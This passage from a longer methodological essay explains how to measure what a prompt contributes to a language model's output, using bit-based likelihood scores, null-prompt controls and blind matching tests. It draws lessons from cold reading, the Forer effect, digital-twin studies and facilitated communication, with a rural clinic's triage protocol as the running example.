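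*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compared two baselines on 26 open models and 9,691 prompt-response pairs: an empty user turn in the normal chat template, and an average over ten prompts borrowed from other pairs. The models' average scores under the two baselines had a correlation of 0.81 and a rank correlation of 0.69. An empty turn is therefore a fair substitute for the ten-prompt average when ranking models, but not when measuring how many bits a prompt contributed.

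The average in that comparison leaves out the real prompt, so the score has no cap either. For the clinic, averaging over the other 19 prompts would give 12 bits instead of 4.32. In their main experiments, Oyama and colleagues used the empty turn as the baseline for 10,000 pairs, and all eight models they list averaged at least 38 bits. If the baseline had been an average over all 10,000 prompts, including the real one, no output could have scored more than 13.3 bits.

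### The score as a percentage

Some evaluators want to know what share of a text came from the person who wrote the prompt. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, divide the score by the number of bits the output would take without the prompt:

share = [ log₂ P(output | prompt) − log₂ P(output) ] / [ −log₂ P(output) ]

They are a different group from the Xie and colleagues who described prompting as inference about a hidden task. For the clinic, the share is 300 / 1,400, or 21%, with the empty turn as the baseline, and 12 / 1,112, or about 1%, with the frame-only prompt as the baseline.

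Xie and colleagues tested the measure on paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems, with 2,000 texts in each domain. They gave models four kinds of input: the full text with a request to polish it, a summary, a title, or a subject of a few words. Poems had no subject level, because their titles were already so short. With both open models used for the main test, Llama 3 and Mixtral, the scores fell as expected in every domain, from polishing to summary to title to subject.

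This test is fairly easy because ranking the inputs by word count would produce the same order. The news articles averaged 533 words, their summaries 78, their titles nine and their subjects four. Comparing two prompts of equal length, one informative and one vague, would have been a harder test.

The researchers also asked three people to compare 1,500 pairs of examples and say which one showed more human contribution. The majority agreed with the measure on 95.93% of the pairs. But the researchers had included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which removed the close calls, and most of the disagreements were on pairs that differed by less than 0.2. The result shows that people usually agree with the measure when the scores clearly differ, but not that the measure is right about 96% of the time. For example, if 40% of randomly chosen pairs had smaller gaps and people agreed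 with the measure on 60% of those, overall agreement would be about 82%. The instructions also told the annotators to judge the proportion of information that came from the human, so they were applying the researchers' definition of contribution rather than their own.

Xie and colleagues also built a second version for cases where nobody has the prompt. It estimates the smallest human contribution that could plausibly have led to the text. This version agreed with the annotators on 92.87% of the same pairs, compared with 95.93% for the first version. Most of the agreement could therefore come from how predictable the outputs are, which is only indirect evidence of what the prompts contributed.

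The percentage also falls as the output gets longer. When Xie and colleagues asked for longer texts from the same titles, the measured contribution fell, as their definition implies. If the manager asked for 1,800 words instead of 900, the clinic's details might contribute the same 12 bits but a smaller percentage. The number of bits is usually more useful than the percentage for comparing prompts.

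### When the model thinks first

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning, often called thinking, before they answer, which complicates the score. The probability of an answer depends on the thinking that precedes it, so the overall probability is an average over all the thinking the model might have done. A few rare passages that make the answer much more likely can dominate that average. A good hint may also help mainly by letting the model reach the same answer with less thinking, which a comparison of final probabilities would miss.

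Pass deals with the first problem with an idea from the theory of computation. A program that uses chance can read its coin flips from a "random tape", which doesn't count towards the program's length. Pass treats the model's thinking as the tape. It samples a passage of thinking and measures how hard the answer is to produce after that passage, without counting how unlikely the passage was.

For the second problem, Pass adds a charge for computation. The evaluator cuts the thinking off after t tokens, makes the model answer at that point, and calculates

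difficulty = −log₂ P(output | prompt, first t thinking tokens) + log₂ cost(t)

The evaluator does this for every possible t and keeps the lowest result. Because the charge is logarithmic, doubling the computation adds one bit, exactly as halving the probability does. After repeating the procedure on many separate runs with and without the prompt, the evaluator takes the median of each set:

value of the prompt = median difficulty without it − median difficulty with it

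The median describes a typical run, so one lucky thought in a billion hardly affects it.

If each attempt takes c units of computation and succeeds with probability g, one success takes c / g units on average, and the difficulty is log₂(c / g). A contribution of b bits therefore means that reproducing the output typically takes 2ᵇ times as much computation without the prompt as with it. Suppose a typical run without a hint uses 8,000 units and has a 25% chance of giving the right answer, while a run with the hint uses 2,000 units and has a 50% chance. The expected computation for one right answer is 32,000 units without the hint and 4,000 with it, so the hint contributes three bits. Two come from using a quarter of the computation per run and one from doubling the probability.

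This measure counts the bits needed to reproduce one exact output from thinking that has already happened. Getting something equally good could take far fewer. For the clinic, including computation in the measure would matter little. If the details halved the computation needed for each attempt, they would save one bit, while the exact wording of a 900-word document accounts for hundreds.

### A correct hint that first makes the answer less likely

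Pass illustrated the method on 12 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems with worked solutions. The hint for each problem was the first step of its solution. In one problem, 300 birds visit a lake on the first day, twice as many on the second, and 200 fewer than that on the third. The answer is the three-day total of 1,300, and the hint was the calculation that 600 birds visited on the second day. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, attempted each problem 64 times with the hint and 64 times without it.

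For six problems, the hint had a positive value at all three points Pass examined: the median and the 20th and 80th percentiles of difficulty. Yet in five of these six, the hint made the correct answer less likely if the model had to answer at once. Perhaps an intermediate result such as 600 competed with the final answer. But with the hint, the model needed less thinking before the correct answer became likely. A score based only on immediate probabilities, such as Xie and colleagues' measure, would have made these five hints look harmful.

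On the other six problems, the hint hurt, made little difference, or had mixed effects, such as helping at one percentile and hurting at another. A correct step that is useful to a person may therefore not help a model.

Pass presents this as an illustration, and it can't show how common the reversal is. The model was very small, there were only 12 problems, and the "five of six" comes from problems selected because the hint had helped. The medians are also imprecise. With 64 runs per condition, Pass's error bound guarantees only that both sample medians lie between the true 30th and 70th percentiles, with a probability of about 98%.

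The hint's placement also mattered. Pass inserted it into the model's thinking, as if the model had already worked it out. In a preliminary comparison, the same sentence had much less effect in the user's message, where most people would put it.

### Counting lucky runs and searching for shorter prompts

A median can miss a real improvement. Suppose a computer can check answers, and a hint raises the share of runs that find a correct answer from 10% to 40%. More than half of the runs still fail with the hint, so the medians with and without it are both infinite, and Pass's value is undefined.

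Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, use a measure that would detect this improvement. If F(t) is the probability of finding a verified answer within t steps, then restarting after every t steps takes t / F(t) steps on average to get one success. Their measure is the smallest such average over all cut-offs t. If the only sensible cut-off is 10,000 steps, the hint reduces the expected number of steps from 100,000 to 25,000, so it is worth two bits. Any answer that passes the check counts, whatever its wording.

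The drawback is that very rare successes can determine the result. If one run in a million finds a shortcut, the evaluator may need millions of runs to measure its effect. Pass shows that the two approaches are closely related. In tasks with a checker, if we add a penalty for how rare a good run is and then choose the best percentile instead of the median, we get the logarithm of Achille and Soatto's measure. The median is much easier to estimate, but their measure is better for a user who can make many attempts and needs only one to succeed.

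*Prompting Complexity* (Cosma, 2026) defines a text's prompting complexity as the length of the shortest plausible prompt that makes a given model produce it when decoding involves no randomness. This measures the target text rather than a particular prompt. Whatever the shortest prompt leaves out has to come from the model's weights, its chat template and the other parts of the system. The clinic's own triage protocol would therefore need a longer prompt than a standard protocol, which could need only a very short one.

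The manager can use this to test whether the original 16 words specified the protocol. If they did, greedy decoding from them would return it, and a single run could show that it doesn't. Cosma also defines a version that accepts approximate matches, which would be fairer to the manager.

Finding the shortest prompt is much harder. With a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, there are about 10⁵³ possible ten-token prompts. If a 60-word prompt works, the shortest working prompt has at most 60 words, but it could have fewer.

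The shortest or most effective prompt may not describe the target. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict coin flips. Its simplest example is an ideal predictor for coins that land heads either 20% or 70% of the time. The best prompt for getting 70% heads is all heads, rather than a sequence with 70% heads, because it identifies the right coin fastest. A prompt can likewise select a text without containing it, so the six-token seed for the Harry Potter novel could score a huge number of bits against an empty prompt.

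### Random padding and exact wording

The score can rise without the protocol improving. Suppose the manager adds a random 20-character reference code to the prompt and asks the model to print it at the end. If each character is one of 32 symbols, the frame-only prompt has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of producing the code. The full prompt makes it almost certain, so the score rises from 12 bits to about 112. Pass gives the example of a random string attached to a mathematical proof. The prompt that supplies the string gets credit for it, even though it contributes nothing to the mathematics.

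Xie and colleagues tried to inflate their measure by telling the model to use words it rarely uses or to mimic human writing, and found little effect. But neither instruction gave the model anything specific to copy, so this doesn't rule out inflating the measure with padding.

Differences in wording cause a similar problem. "Keep the door locked" and "Don't unlock the entrance" tell the nurse much the same thing in different words. If the prompt's formal tone makes the model write formally, the score also includes the bits that come from that formality. When Xie and colleagues asked for news articles in four different styles, their results changed little, but they were comparing inputs as different as a full article and a title. The clinic's details account for only about 1% of the bits in the output, so a small effect of style could easily hide their contribution.

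Pass suggests having another model rewrite the output with the same meaning and scoring the new version, since rewriting might remove padding. Nobody has tested this yet, and the rewriter might well copy a reference code because it looks important. Pass also suggests scoring a standard representation of the result instead of its exact text. This could be a checker's verdict for a proof, or the answers to the 12 yes-or-no questions for the clinic.

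The counts from the null-prompt control are enough to calculate such a score. For each clause, the manager compares how often it appeared with each prompt:

| Counter-default clause | Full prompt | Frame-only prompt | Bits if present | Bits if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door | 62% | 2% | 5.0 | −1.4 |
| Volunteer driver | 44% | 2% | 4.5 | −0.8 |
| Morning calls | 54% | 16% | 1.8 | −0.9 |

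An output with all three clauses scores about 11 bits if the clauses appear independently. The quarry's medic never appeared with either prompt, so we can't calculate a ratio for him from the counts. The random code now adds nothing to the score because no question covers it.

Small counts make the bit estimates very uncertain. The locked door appeared in one of the 50 frame-only outputs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to about 11%. Its presence could therefore be worth anywhere from 2.5 to 10 bits. The manager would need several hundred frame-only outputs to narrow this range.

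### When the model's probabilities are hidden

A score based on the exact text requires the probability of every token, and services such as ChatGPT don't release these probabilities. Pass's method needs even more access, because the evaluator has to cut off the model's thinking at different points and make it answer. The company that runs the model could do all this, but the clinic's manager couldn't.

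One way around this is to score the text with an open model. Xie and colleagues used Llama 3 and an open model from Mistral to score texts by GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Scores were still generally highest for polishing, followed by summary, title and subject. Xie and colleagues suggest that this works because language models learn much the same general knowledge, and because the four kinds of input differ far more than the models do.

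That reasoning doesn't extend to small differences, because scoring with a substitute model measures how much the prompt helps the substitute predict the output. Suppose a leading model includes an instruction for the nurse to lock the door in most protocols, but a small open model rarely does. If the prompt hints at danger, the small model may assign that clause a much higher probability with the prompt than without it. The manager would then credit the prompt with a clause that the leading model would have included anyway. For a closed model, the clause counts are safer because they need only the model's own outputs.

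## Cold reading: how readers find meaning in generic text

To count clauses, someone has to judge whether each output contains them. A manager who knows the clinic's protocol by heart may see it in sentences that would fit any clinic. Fortune-tellers rely on the same tendency in cold reading. They make generic statements and use the listener's reactions, so that the listener credits them with specific knowledge.

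### How a reading works

Hyman (1977), a psychologist who read palms for money as a teenager, describes the method in *Cold Reading*. The cold reader assumes that people are mostly alike and usually come because of love, money or health, and so opens with statements that are true of nearly everyone, or of nearly everyone of the client's age and sex. Some statements can't be wrong. The magician Rowland, in *Full Facts Book of Cold Reading*, describes the "rainbow ruse", which credits the client with both a trait and its opposite, such as being modest in general but the life and soul of the party when the mood is right. Flattery makes the client less likely to object.

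Next the reader fishes, which means phrasing a guess as a question, waiting for a reaction, and restating the guess as a confident assertion if the answer is yes. Hyman advises readers to tell the client in advance that success depends on the client's cooperation, and that the client should reinterpret the message in terms of their own life. He once watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client talked for 75% of the time and afterwards insisted that she hadn't said a word.

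In *The cold reading technique*, Dutton (1988) analysed a medium he calls Betty, who took calls on a radio programme. She couldn't see her callers, so listeners had all the information she had. A caller named Maureen asked for her mother, and then asked whether her mother's sister, her father and her brother were there too. Betty said yes each time. When Maureen didn't recognise a row of brick houses Betty described, Betty said a dear friend had lived there. After Maureen called her mother-in-law "prickly", Betty said the woman had been a little discontented, and Maureen was amazed at how right this was.

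### Forer's 39 identical sketches

The best-known experiment on such statements removed the conversation altogether. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All 39 sketches contained the same 13 statements, most of them from an astrology book. The students, who sat two seats apart and couldn't compare sketches, rated the questionnaire and the sketch from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect):

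| Rating | Questionnaire as a test of personality | Sketch as a description of the student |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 students | 16 students |
| 4 | 25 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The students also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and accepted 10.2 of the 13 on average. Nearly everyone (38 of 39) agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. The number of statements a student accepted was not significantly related to how highly they rated the questionnaire. One student accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2, but rated the questionnaire 4. A clinic manager could likewise find a few good matches in a draft and credit the prompt for the whole draft.

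The students were right to agree with statements that were true of them, but they mistakenly treated that agreement as evidence that the questionnaire worked, when it had played no part in writing the sketch. Psychologists now use the terms Forer effect and Barnum effect for the tendency to accept general descriptions as specific to oneself.

Forer had no comparison group, but later experiments varied what people believed about the source. Dutton describes one by Snyder and Shenkel, in which people rated an identical "horoscope" from 1 to 5. The average was 3.24 among those who had given no birth details, 3.76 among those who had given their month of birth, and 4.38 among those who had given the full date. (Hyman prints 4.98 for the last group, but almost everyone would have had to choose the top rating.) In his own experiment, Hyman told half of a group of students that their sketch came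 from astrology and half that it came from a new personality test. Both halves accepted the individual statements equally, but those told it came from the test rated the whole sketch more highly. This supports Forer's advice to judge statements one at a time.

People respond to supposed AI predictions in much the same way. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) showed 238 people fictitious predictions about how they would invest, supposedly from an AI, astrology and a personality test. Women with bachelor's degrees who received favourable predictions, the study's reference group, rated the AI's validity at an estimated 5.1 out of 7. Unfavourable predictions lowered validity ratings by about 1.2 points. People who believed the AI also tended to believe the astrology, although some of this correlation could come from people who give everything high ratings.

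### Reading the protocol into the draft

Suppose a draft tells the nurse to "secure the premises", "consider alternative transport", "work with local partners" and "follow up vulnerable callers". The clinic's manager thinks of the locked door, the volunteer driver, the quarry's medic and the six o'clock calls, and counts four matches with the clinic's protocol. But the manager supplied those details. The draft's instructions would fit almost any clinic, and a colleague who had never seen the protocol couldn't recover any of its four rules from them.

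Careful readers can do this too. Hyman argues that cold reading exploits how people ordinarily understand language, since listeners always fill in what the speaker leaves out. He describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which people explained a personal problem and then asked a counsellor in the next room yes-or-no questions. The answers came from a table of random numbers, yet the typical participant felt that the counsellor had understood the problem and was giving sound advice.

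Hyman came to believe in palmistry because his clients were so satisfied. A colleague then suggested telling clients the opposite of what their palms indicated, and they were just as satisfied with these readings. This was in effect a swap control. The manager could do the same with a draft written for the island clinic by counting how many of the home clinic's rules appear in it.

### Telling the model during the conversation

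A long chat can produce a match in a different way. Suppose the manager reads the first draft and asks, "What about callers from the quarry?" The model adds a paragraph about industrial injuries. The manager replies that the quarry has its own medic, and the next draft sends those calls to the medic. After a few more exchanges, the protocol contains all 12 clauses, and the manager misremembers it as the product of a short prompt.

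The final draft contains the rule about the medic because the manager typed it in a later message, so it is a mistake to credit the first prompt with it. By contrast, when the manager reads the rule about the locked door into "secure the premises", neither the messages nor the draft contain that rule.

The manager can also leak information without mentioning any rules. A yes-or-no reaction carries up to one bit, so 20 reactions such as "closer" or "not like that" could in principle pick out one possibility from about a million. Real reactions carry less, because some are predictable and the model won't use them all efficiently. Still, a patient manager could steer a draft much closer to the clinic's protocol and sincerely believe that the model did it without help.

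Hyman called Joseph Weizenbaum's Doctor, an early chat program, a primitive cold reader. It turned users' sentences into questions and used stock phrases when it couldn't. Current models make far better use of what people tell them, so users can contribute more to the output over a conversation. Unlike most séances, a chat leaves a transcript, so the manager can check who first mentioned the medic and when.

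### When another model does the judging

Using a second model to score the draft doesn't automatically solve the problem. If that model also receives the clinic's protocol, it has the same target information as the manager and may count "secure the premises" as a match for the locked door.

The evidence on whether models make this error is mostly indirect. Yang and colleagues' model judge rarely disagreed with a human reviewer, which is encouraging for narrow questions about a single requirement. But the reviewer also knew the requirements, so both could have been too generous in the same places. The best-of-N experiment described earlier shows that a scoring model can give a high score to an answer that is plausible but not good.

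The manager can measure the error by giving the judge drafts from the frame-only prompt. Suppose a careful person finds the locked door in one of 50 such drafts, and the judge finds it in that one and ten others. The judge's false-positive rate is then 10 in 49, or about 20%. Asking the judge to quote the sentence that meets each clause would make such errors easier to spot.

### Are chatbots mechanical psychics?

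In *The LLMentalist Effect* (2023), the web developer Baldur Bjarnason compares chatbots with psychics. He argues that enthusiasts are the most likely to use chatbots, and that hype prepares them to see intelligence. He says the replies then seem specific to the user but are "statistically generic", and that the user finds the relevance in them. He suspects that training on human ratings makes this worse, because raters who lack the time or knowledge to check facts will reward a confident tone. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *LLMs aren’t very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*, praised the analysis, while a blog reply, *A psychic’s con* (2025), objected that the title primes readers to be sceptical.

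The comparison gives a good reason to distrust testimonials. Astrologers' clients also report amazing accuracy, and Dutton mentions an astrologer who got that reaction to a horoscope he later realised he had miscalculated. User satisfaction alone is therefore weak evidence that a prompt conveyed something.

But Bjarnason gives no measurements, and his argument moves too quickly from "statistically likely" to "generic". A probable reply to a specific prompt can be very specific. For example, the likely continuation of "17 × 23 =" is 391, which is the wrong answer to almost every other multiplication. The reader's willingness to believe also can't explain why a program passes its tests or a proof passes a computer check. The biology agents described earlier are another counterexample, since their answers often changed to match the data when the researchers edited it, while a psychic's stock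 speech would stay the same.

Bjarnason argues against the belief that chatbots are intelligent and does not address what a prompt contributed. His warning that readers find meaning in generic text is still useful here, but it does not establish how much of any particular output is generic.

### Accuracy about people and about one person

Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, worked out how to separate general knowledge from knowledge of an individual. He considered judges who predict how other people will fill in a questionnaire, and split their errors into four parts:

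| Part | What the judge has to get right |
|---|---|
| Elevation | The average answer across all people and questions |
| Differential elevation | Which people give higher answers overall |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which questions get higher answers from people in general |
| Differential accuracy | How one person's answer to one question departs from the pattern set by the other three |

A judge can have excellent stereotype accuracy without knowing anything about the person being judged. Forer's sketch is an extreme case, since it described students in general quite well but contained nothing that distinguished one student from another.

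Cronbach also showed that trying to tell people apart can make predictions worse. For a single question, the average squared error that comes from differences between people is

error = p² + a² − 2rpa

where p is the spread (standard deviation) of the predictions, a is the spread of the actual answers and r is the correlation between them. The error is smallest when p = ra. If a teacher's estimates of pupils' IQs have a correlation of 0.5 with the true scores, and the true scores have a standard deviation of 16, the estimates should have a standard deviation of only 8. If p is more than 2ra, the judge would do better to predict the average for everyone, even though the judgements are better than chance.

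### Digital twins and the average person

A model that simulates a particular person is a judge in Cronbach's sense. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested "digital twins", which are models prompted with one real person's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, they compared the twins' answers with those of their human counterparts. They also tried giving the model less information:

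| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the two answers, as a share of the scale. The correlation is calculated across people for each outcome, so it measures how well the model's answers distinguish them. The model's accuracy was 0.748 with about 128,000 characters of personal information and 0.734 with none, a difference of 0.014. The correlation did rise, so the answers reflected some of that information. The empty prompt's correlation of 0.080 is surprising, because identical prompts can't distinguish people. It may have arisen because participants in some of the studies saw different versions of a question.

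In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) used an even simpler baseline, which predicts that each person will give the average answer of the other participants. It beat the models in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. On the twins' data it scored 76.9, against 75.8 for the best version of the twins. The baseline needs other people's answers, so it can't replace a model on a question nobody has answered, but it is a fair test of whether a model's accuracy comes from information about the individual.

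Ahn and colleagues then subtracted the average answer to each question from both the predictions and the real answers. What remained of the twins' predictions accounted for 4.44% of the variation between people. When they randomly reassigned the predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the figure never exceeded 0.036%. So the personal information had a small effect specific to each person.

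Some of the variation is noise that no model could predict. In a related dataset, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variation was stable. The model accounted for 5.28%. A simple regression on the same personal records reached 15.35%, which suggests that the records contained information the model didn't use, though the regression had also learned from other participants' answers to each question. Ahn and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so newer models may do better.

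Cronbach's formula helps explain why the average answer was more accurate than the twins' answers. The twins' answers varied about 63% as much as people's did, but their correlation of roughly 0.2 with people's answers justified only 20%. With those figures, the twins' squared error is about 14% larger than if they had all given the average answer. This is only a rough explanation, because the accuracy scores use absolute errors, not squared ones. Fine-tuning the model on participants' earlier answers raised the spread to 93% of the human figure, which looks more lifelike. But the model then accounted for less of the variation in people's responses to particular questions, 1.71 percentage points instead of 4.31.

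Models can also rely too heavily on a prompt's description of a person. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated and real answers to the US General Social Survey. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. Changing the stated politics would therefore change the output a great deal. An ablation would correctly show that the prompt had transmitted something, but the output would still caricature many individuals. Similarly, the word "rural" could lead a model to add a passage about long ambulance waits to the protocol of a clinic next door to an ambulance station.

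### Checking a match against other targets

Forer pointed out that having two eyes doesn't distinguish one vertebrate from another. An evaluator can measure this by finding the share q of other targets that a statement also fits. A match then provides log₂(1/q) bits of information. Based on the acceptance counts in Forer's class, a match on being self-critical provides 0.04 bits, and a match on having unrealistic aspirations provides 1.7 bits.

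The clinic's manager could collect protocols from 20 clinics, including this one. If 18 of them have a rule about the nurse's safety, a draft that matches that rule provides 0.15 bits of evidence. If only this clinic keeps the door locked until a second adult arrives, matching that rule provides 4.3 bits. The other 19 clinics should be similar to this one, because a rule common among rural clinics would look distinctive if compared with city hospitals. The manager should also count misses, since a draft with 50 unusual rules may match one or two by luck.

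Including a generic output among those rated directly checks the rater. Hyman describes a study by Norman Sundberg in which 44 students took a well-established personality test and two experienced psychologists wrote a sketch of each student from the results. Each student then received the real sketch and a fake, general one, and 26 of the 44 said the fake described them better. Guessing would give 22 on average, so the result shows only that the students couldn't reliably tell the difference, not that universal statements are more persuasive than tailored ones, as Hyman concludes. If the students had seen only the real sketches, their approval might have been mistaken for evidence that the psychologists had described them individually.

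The shuffled, unlabelled drafts in the null-prompt control already do this for the clinic. Hiding the labels matters because people can use them to find the "right" answer. Dutton reports that people who knew little about astrology picked the description of their own star sign no more often than chance when the descriptions were unlabelled, but clearly more often when they could see the signs. An even stronger test is blind matching, in which a judge has to say which prompt produced each output without being told the source.

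To separate the first prompt's contribution from that of later messages, the manager should save and score the first draft before reacting to it. After that, the manager can score each new draft alongside the message that came before it. An invented chat that starts from the 32-word prompt might go like this:

| Manager's message | Counter-default clauses in the next draft | Likely source of the new clause |
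|---|---|---|
| The 32-word prompt | Locked door | The prompt's hint about safety, or a default |
| "The quarry has its own medic." | Locked door, medic | This message |
| "Could a volunteer fetch them?" | Locked door, medic, driver | This message |
| "Ring everyone over 70 at six." | All four | This message |

The final draft contains all four clauses, but at most one of them can be credited to the original prompt. The manager should write the scores down at the time, because memory is unreliable here too. Three weeks after Forer revealed the trick, he asked 32 of his students to recall how they had rated the sketch. Eight remembered giving it a lower rating than they had, and none remembered giving it a higher one.

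## Testing whether blind readers can match outputs to prompts

A reader who knows a clinic's protocol may see it in a generic draft, but would see it just as easily in a draft written for another clinic. A blind matching test accounts for this by having a judge read a draft without knowing its source, then pick from a list the prompt that produced it. Reading the draft generously can't raise the score, because a phrase like "secure the premises" fits every prompt on the list and the judge can pick only one.

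### Setting up the test

Suppose the managers of 20 rural clinics each write a 32-word prompt that asks for a triage protocol and hints at that clinic's house rules. Our manager's prompt is one of the 20. The test then runs as follows:

1. Generate five drafts from each prompt, using the same model version and settings and a new chat each time. Keep all 100.
2. Remove echoed wording, such as clinic names, titles and opening sentences that restate the request.
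3. Shuffle the drafts and label them with random codes.
4. Show each judge one draft at a time, with the 20 prompts in a new random order. The judges know neither where the drafts came from nor what the manager hopes to find, and they have to pick one prompt every time.
5. Compare the share of correct picks with the 5% that guessing would produce.

The second step, removing copied wording, matters because a judge could match a draft headed "Night triage for a lone nurse" to its prompt by comparing words. That match would show only that the model copied the request. The same removal rule has to apply to every draft, and it has to leave the instructions in place because they are the content under test. Scoring the drafts before and after the removal shows how much of the accuracy came from copying.

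A judge who guesses on all 100 drafts will get five right on average, and will get ten or more right less than 3% of the time. This calculation assumes the picks are independent, but a judge who misunderstands one clinic's prompt may get all five of its drafts wrong. A safer method is to randomly reassign the 20 prompts to the 20 groups of drafts thousands of times, and count how often this produces at least as many matches as the judge actually got.

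The test needs drafts from all 20 prompts. If every draft came from our clinic's prompt, a judge who always picked the most typical-sounding prompt could score 100% without reading the drafts. A manager who cares about only one prompt can compare how often judges pick it for its own drafts with how often they pick it for drafts from the frame-only prompt.

### Which prompts to put on the list

The wrong options, called distractors, determine what a high score means:

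| Distractors | What a judge could go by | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for cake recipes or travel plans | The topic | The prompt conveyed that this was about triage |
| Triage prompts for city hospitals | The setting | The prompt conveyed a small rural clinic |
| Triage prompts for rural clinics with one night nurse | The house rules | The prompt conveyed details of this clinic |
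| Paraphrases of the clinic's own prompt | Tone and emphasis | The exact wording mattered |

Kamitani and Shirakawa warn that if the distractors come from a different category than the target, a judge can pick out the target by one coarse feature. In tests of pictures reconstructed from brain scans, brightness alone might be enough. They recommend choosing distractors from the target's category.

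Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaEval*, chose close distractors systematically. In their test, a model gets two turns of dialogue and the first speaker's name, and must identify the second speaker, usually from four candidates. For the dialogues from novels and screenplays, three programs each measured how similar the character descriptions were and picked the wrong character closest to the right one. The researchers also dropped replies of under 25 tokens and cases that were easy for a strong model, many of which revealed the speaker's name.

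Distractors can also be too similar to the real prompt. If two managers wrote nearly the same prompt, even a perfect judge could only guess between them, and the score would understate what both prompts conveyed. Running the test once with city hospitals and once with similar rural clinics would show how much detail the drafts carry.

### Whose words did the children type?

Researchers used the same logic to test facilitated communication, a method for people with autism or severe intellectual disabilities. A facilitator supports the person's hand or arm while the person points to letters. Children diagnosed with severe disabilities seemed to produce fluent sentences this way. Their schools and families believed the words were the children's own, but the sentences alone couldn't show whether the child or the facilitator had written them.

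Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (*Mental Retardation*, 1993) tested 12 people in an autism programme and the nine people who facilitated for them. In one condition, they showed each member of a pair a picture at the same time, sometimes the same picture and sometimes different ones. When the pictures differed, the pairs typed correct labels only for the facilitator's picture.

*Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014) reports a larger set of tests on 11 children in Finland who had used the method for one to three years. When the facilitator knew the answer, 81 of 100 responses were correct, compared with three of 190 correct or partly correct when the facilitator had seen nothing or something different from what the child saw.

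The wrong answers showed that the words came from the facilitators. In one task, the child saw a picture of a car, a train, a cup or a glass, while the facilitator had a sheet with four other pictures. All 34 answers were wrong. Ten were nonsense, and 13 of the other 24 described things that appeared only in the facilitator's pictures, such as a person standing at a bus stop. In another task, the child saw a rabbit asleep in a cage and the facilitator saw only the word "sleeps". One pair typed that a girl was sleeping in bed and it was night. None of the answers mentioned a rabbit or a cage. The facilitators apparently built a plausible scene around the one word they had, much as a language model might.

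Supporters of the method objected that formal tests make people anxious and that some users have trouble finding exact words. Saloviita and colleagues therefore held the sessions with the school's own speech therapist and accepted approximate answers. The pairs named almost the same set of familiar objects correctly 2% of the time when the facilitator's eyes were closed and 83% when they were open, a difference that anxiety can't easily explain. The study relied on closed eyes instead of a screen, which was a weakness, but peeking would have raised the blind scores.

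A manager who steers a chat could, like a facilitator, supply the content without realizing it. To test this, a colleague could start a chat from one of the 20 prompts and show the manager only the drafts. The manager would then ask for changes as usual. If the chat began with another clinic's prompt and the quarry's medic still appears in the final draft, the manager supplied that detail.

### What one correct pick is worth

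In Kamitani and Shirakawa's example, a genuine reconstruction from a brain scan looks realistic 95% of the time and a spurious one 90% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, as it was for the clinic's convincing draft. They then ask whether a judge can use the reconstruction to pick the true picture out of 100 candidates. If the judge succeeds 90% of the time with genuine reconstructions and 1% of the time with spurious ones, the ratio is 90. They assumed these probabilities and did not measure them, but the contrast would hold even if the probabilities changed a lot.

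If judges can only guess at random on uninformative outputs, a correct pick from k prompts has a likelihood ratio of p × k, where p is their accuracy on informative outputs. For example, if judges match 60% of the clinics' drafts to the right one of 20 prompts, a correct pick has a ratio of 12. With only two prompts, the ratio can't exceed 2, however good the judges are.

Kamitani and Shirakawa call p × k an optimistic estimate, because clues in the test can raise the chance rate above 1 in k. Suppose our clinic's prompt sounds so typical that judges pick it for 15% of drafts from the frame-only prompt. The ratio for a correct pick of that prompt is then 0.60 / 0.15 = 4 instead of 12.

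Matching scores seem to fall when the input carries less information. Zhang, Liang and Zhou put published results for five brain-decoding methods on a common forced-choice scale. Accuracy was 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points lower for pictures people imagined than for pictures they saw. The reviewers treat this as a rough signal because the original studies weren't designed for the comparison.

### Scoring in the generator's own terms

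A matching test can still mislead if the scoring uses the same measure that shaped the output. In the reanalysis described earlier, rebuilt images scored about 75% when compared with their targets by CLIP features, but close to the 50% chance level when compared by pixels, and they looked quite different from the targets. CLIP is a model that represents the content of pictures as lists of numbers. The method had adjusted each image until its CLIP features matched those decoded from the brain, so scoring by CLIP features mainly checked that the adjustment had worked.

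Kamitani and Shirakawa classify this as leakage, which seems too strong. The method got the features from brain activity, and an uninformative scan should have produced a score near 50% even on a CLIP-based measure. So the 75% score suggests that the method recovered some information about the content, although the test used only ten natural pictures. It doesn't establish the claim that the images resembled what the person saw or imagined.

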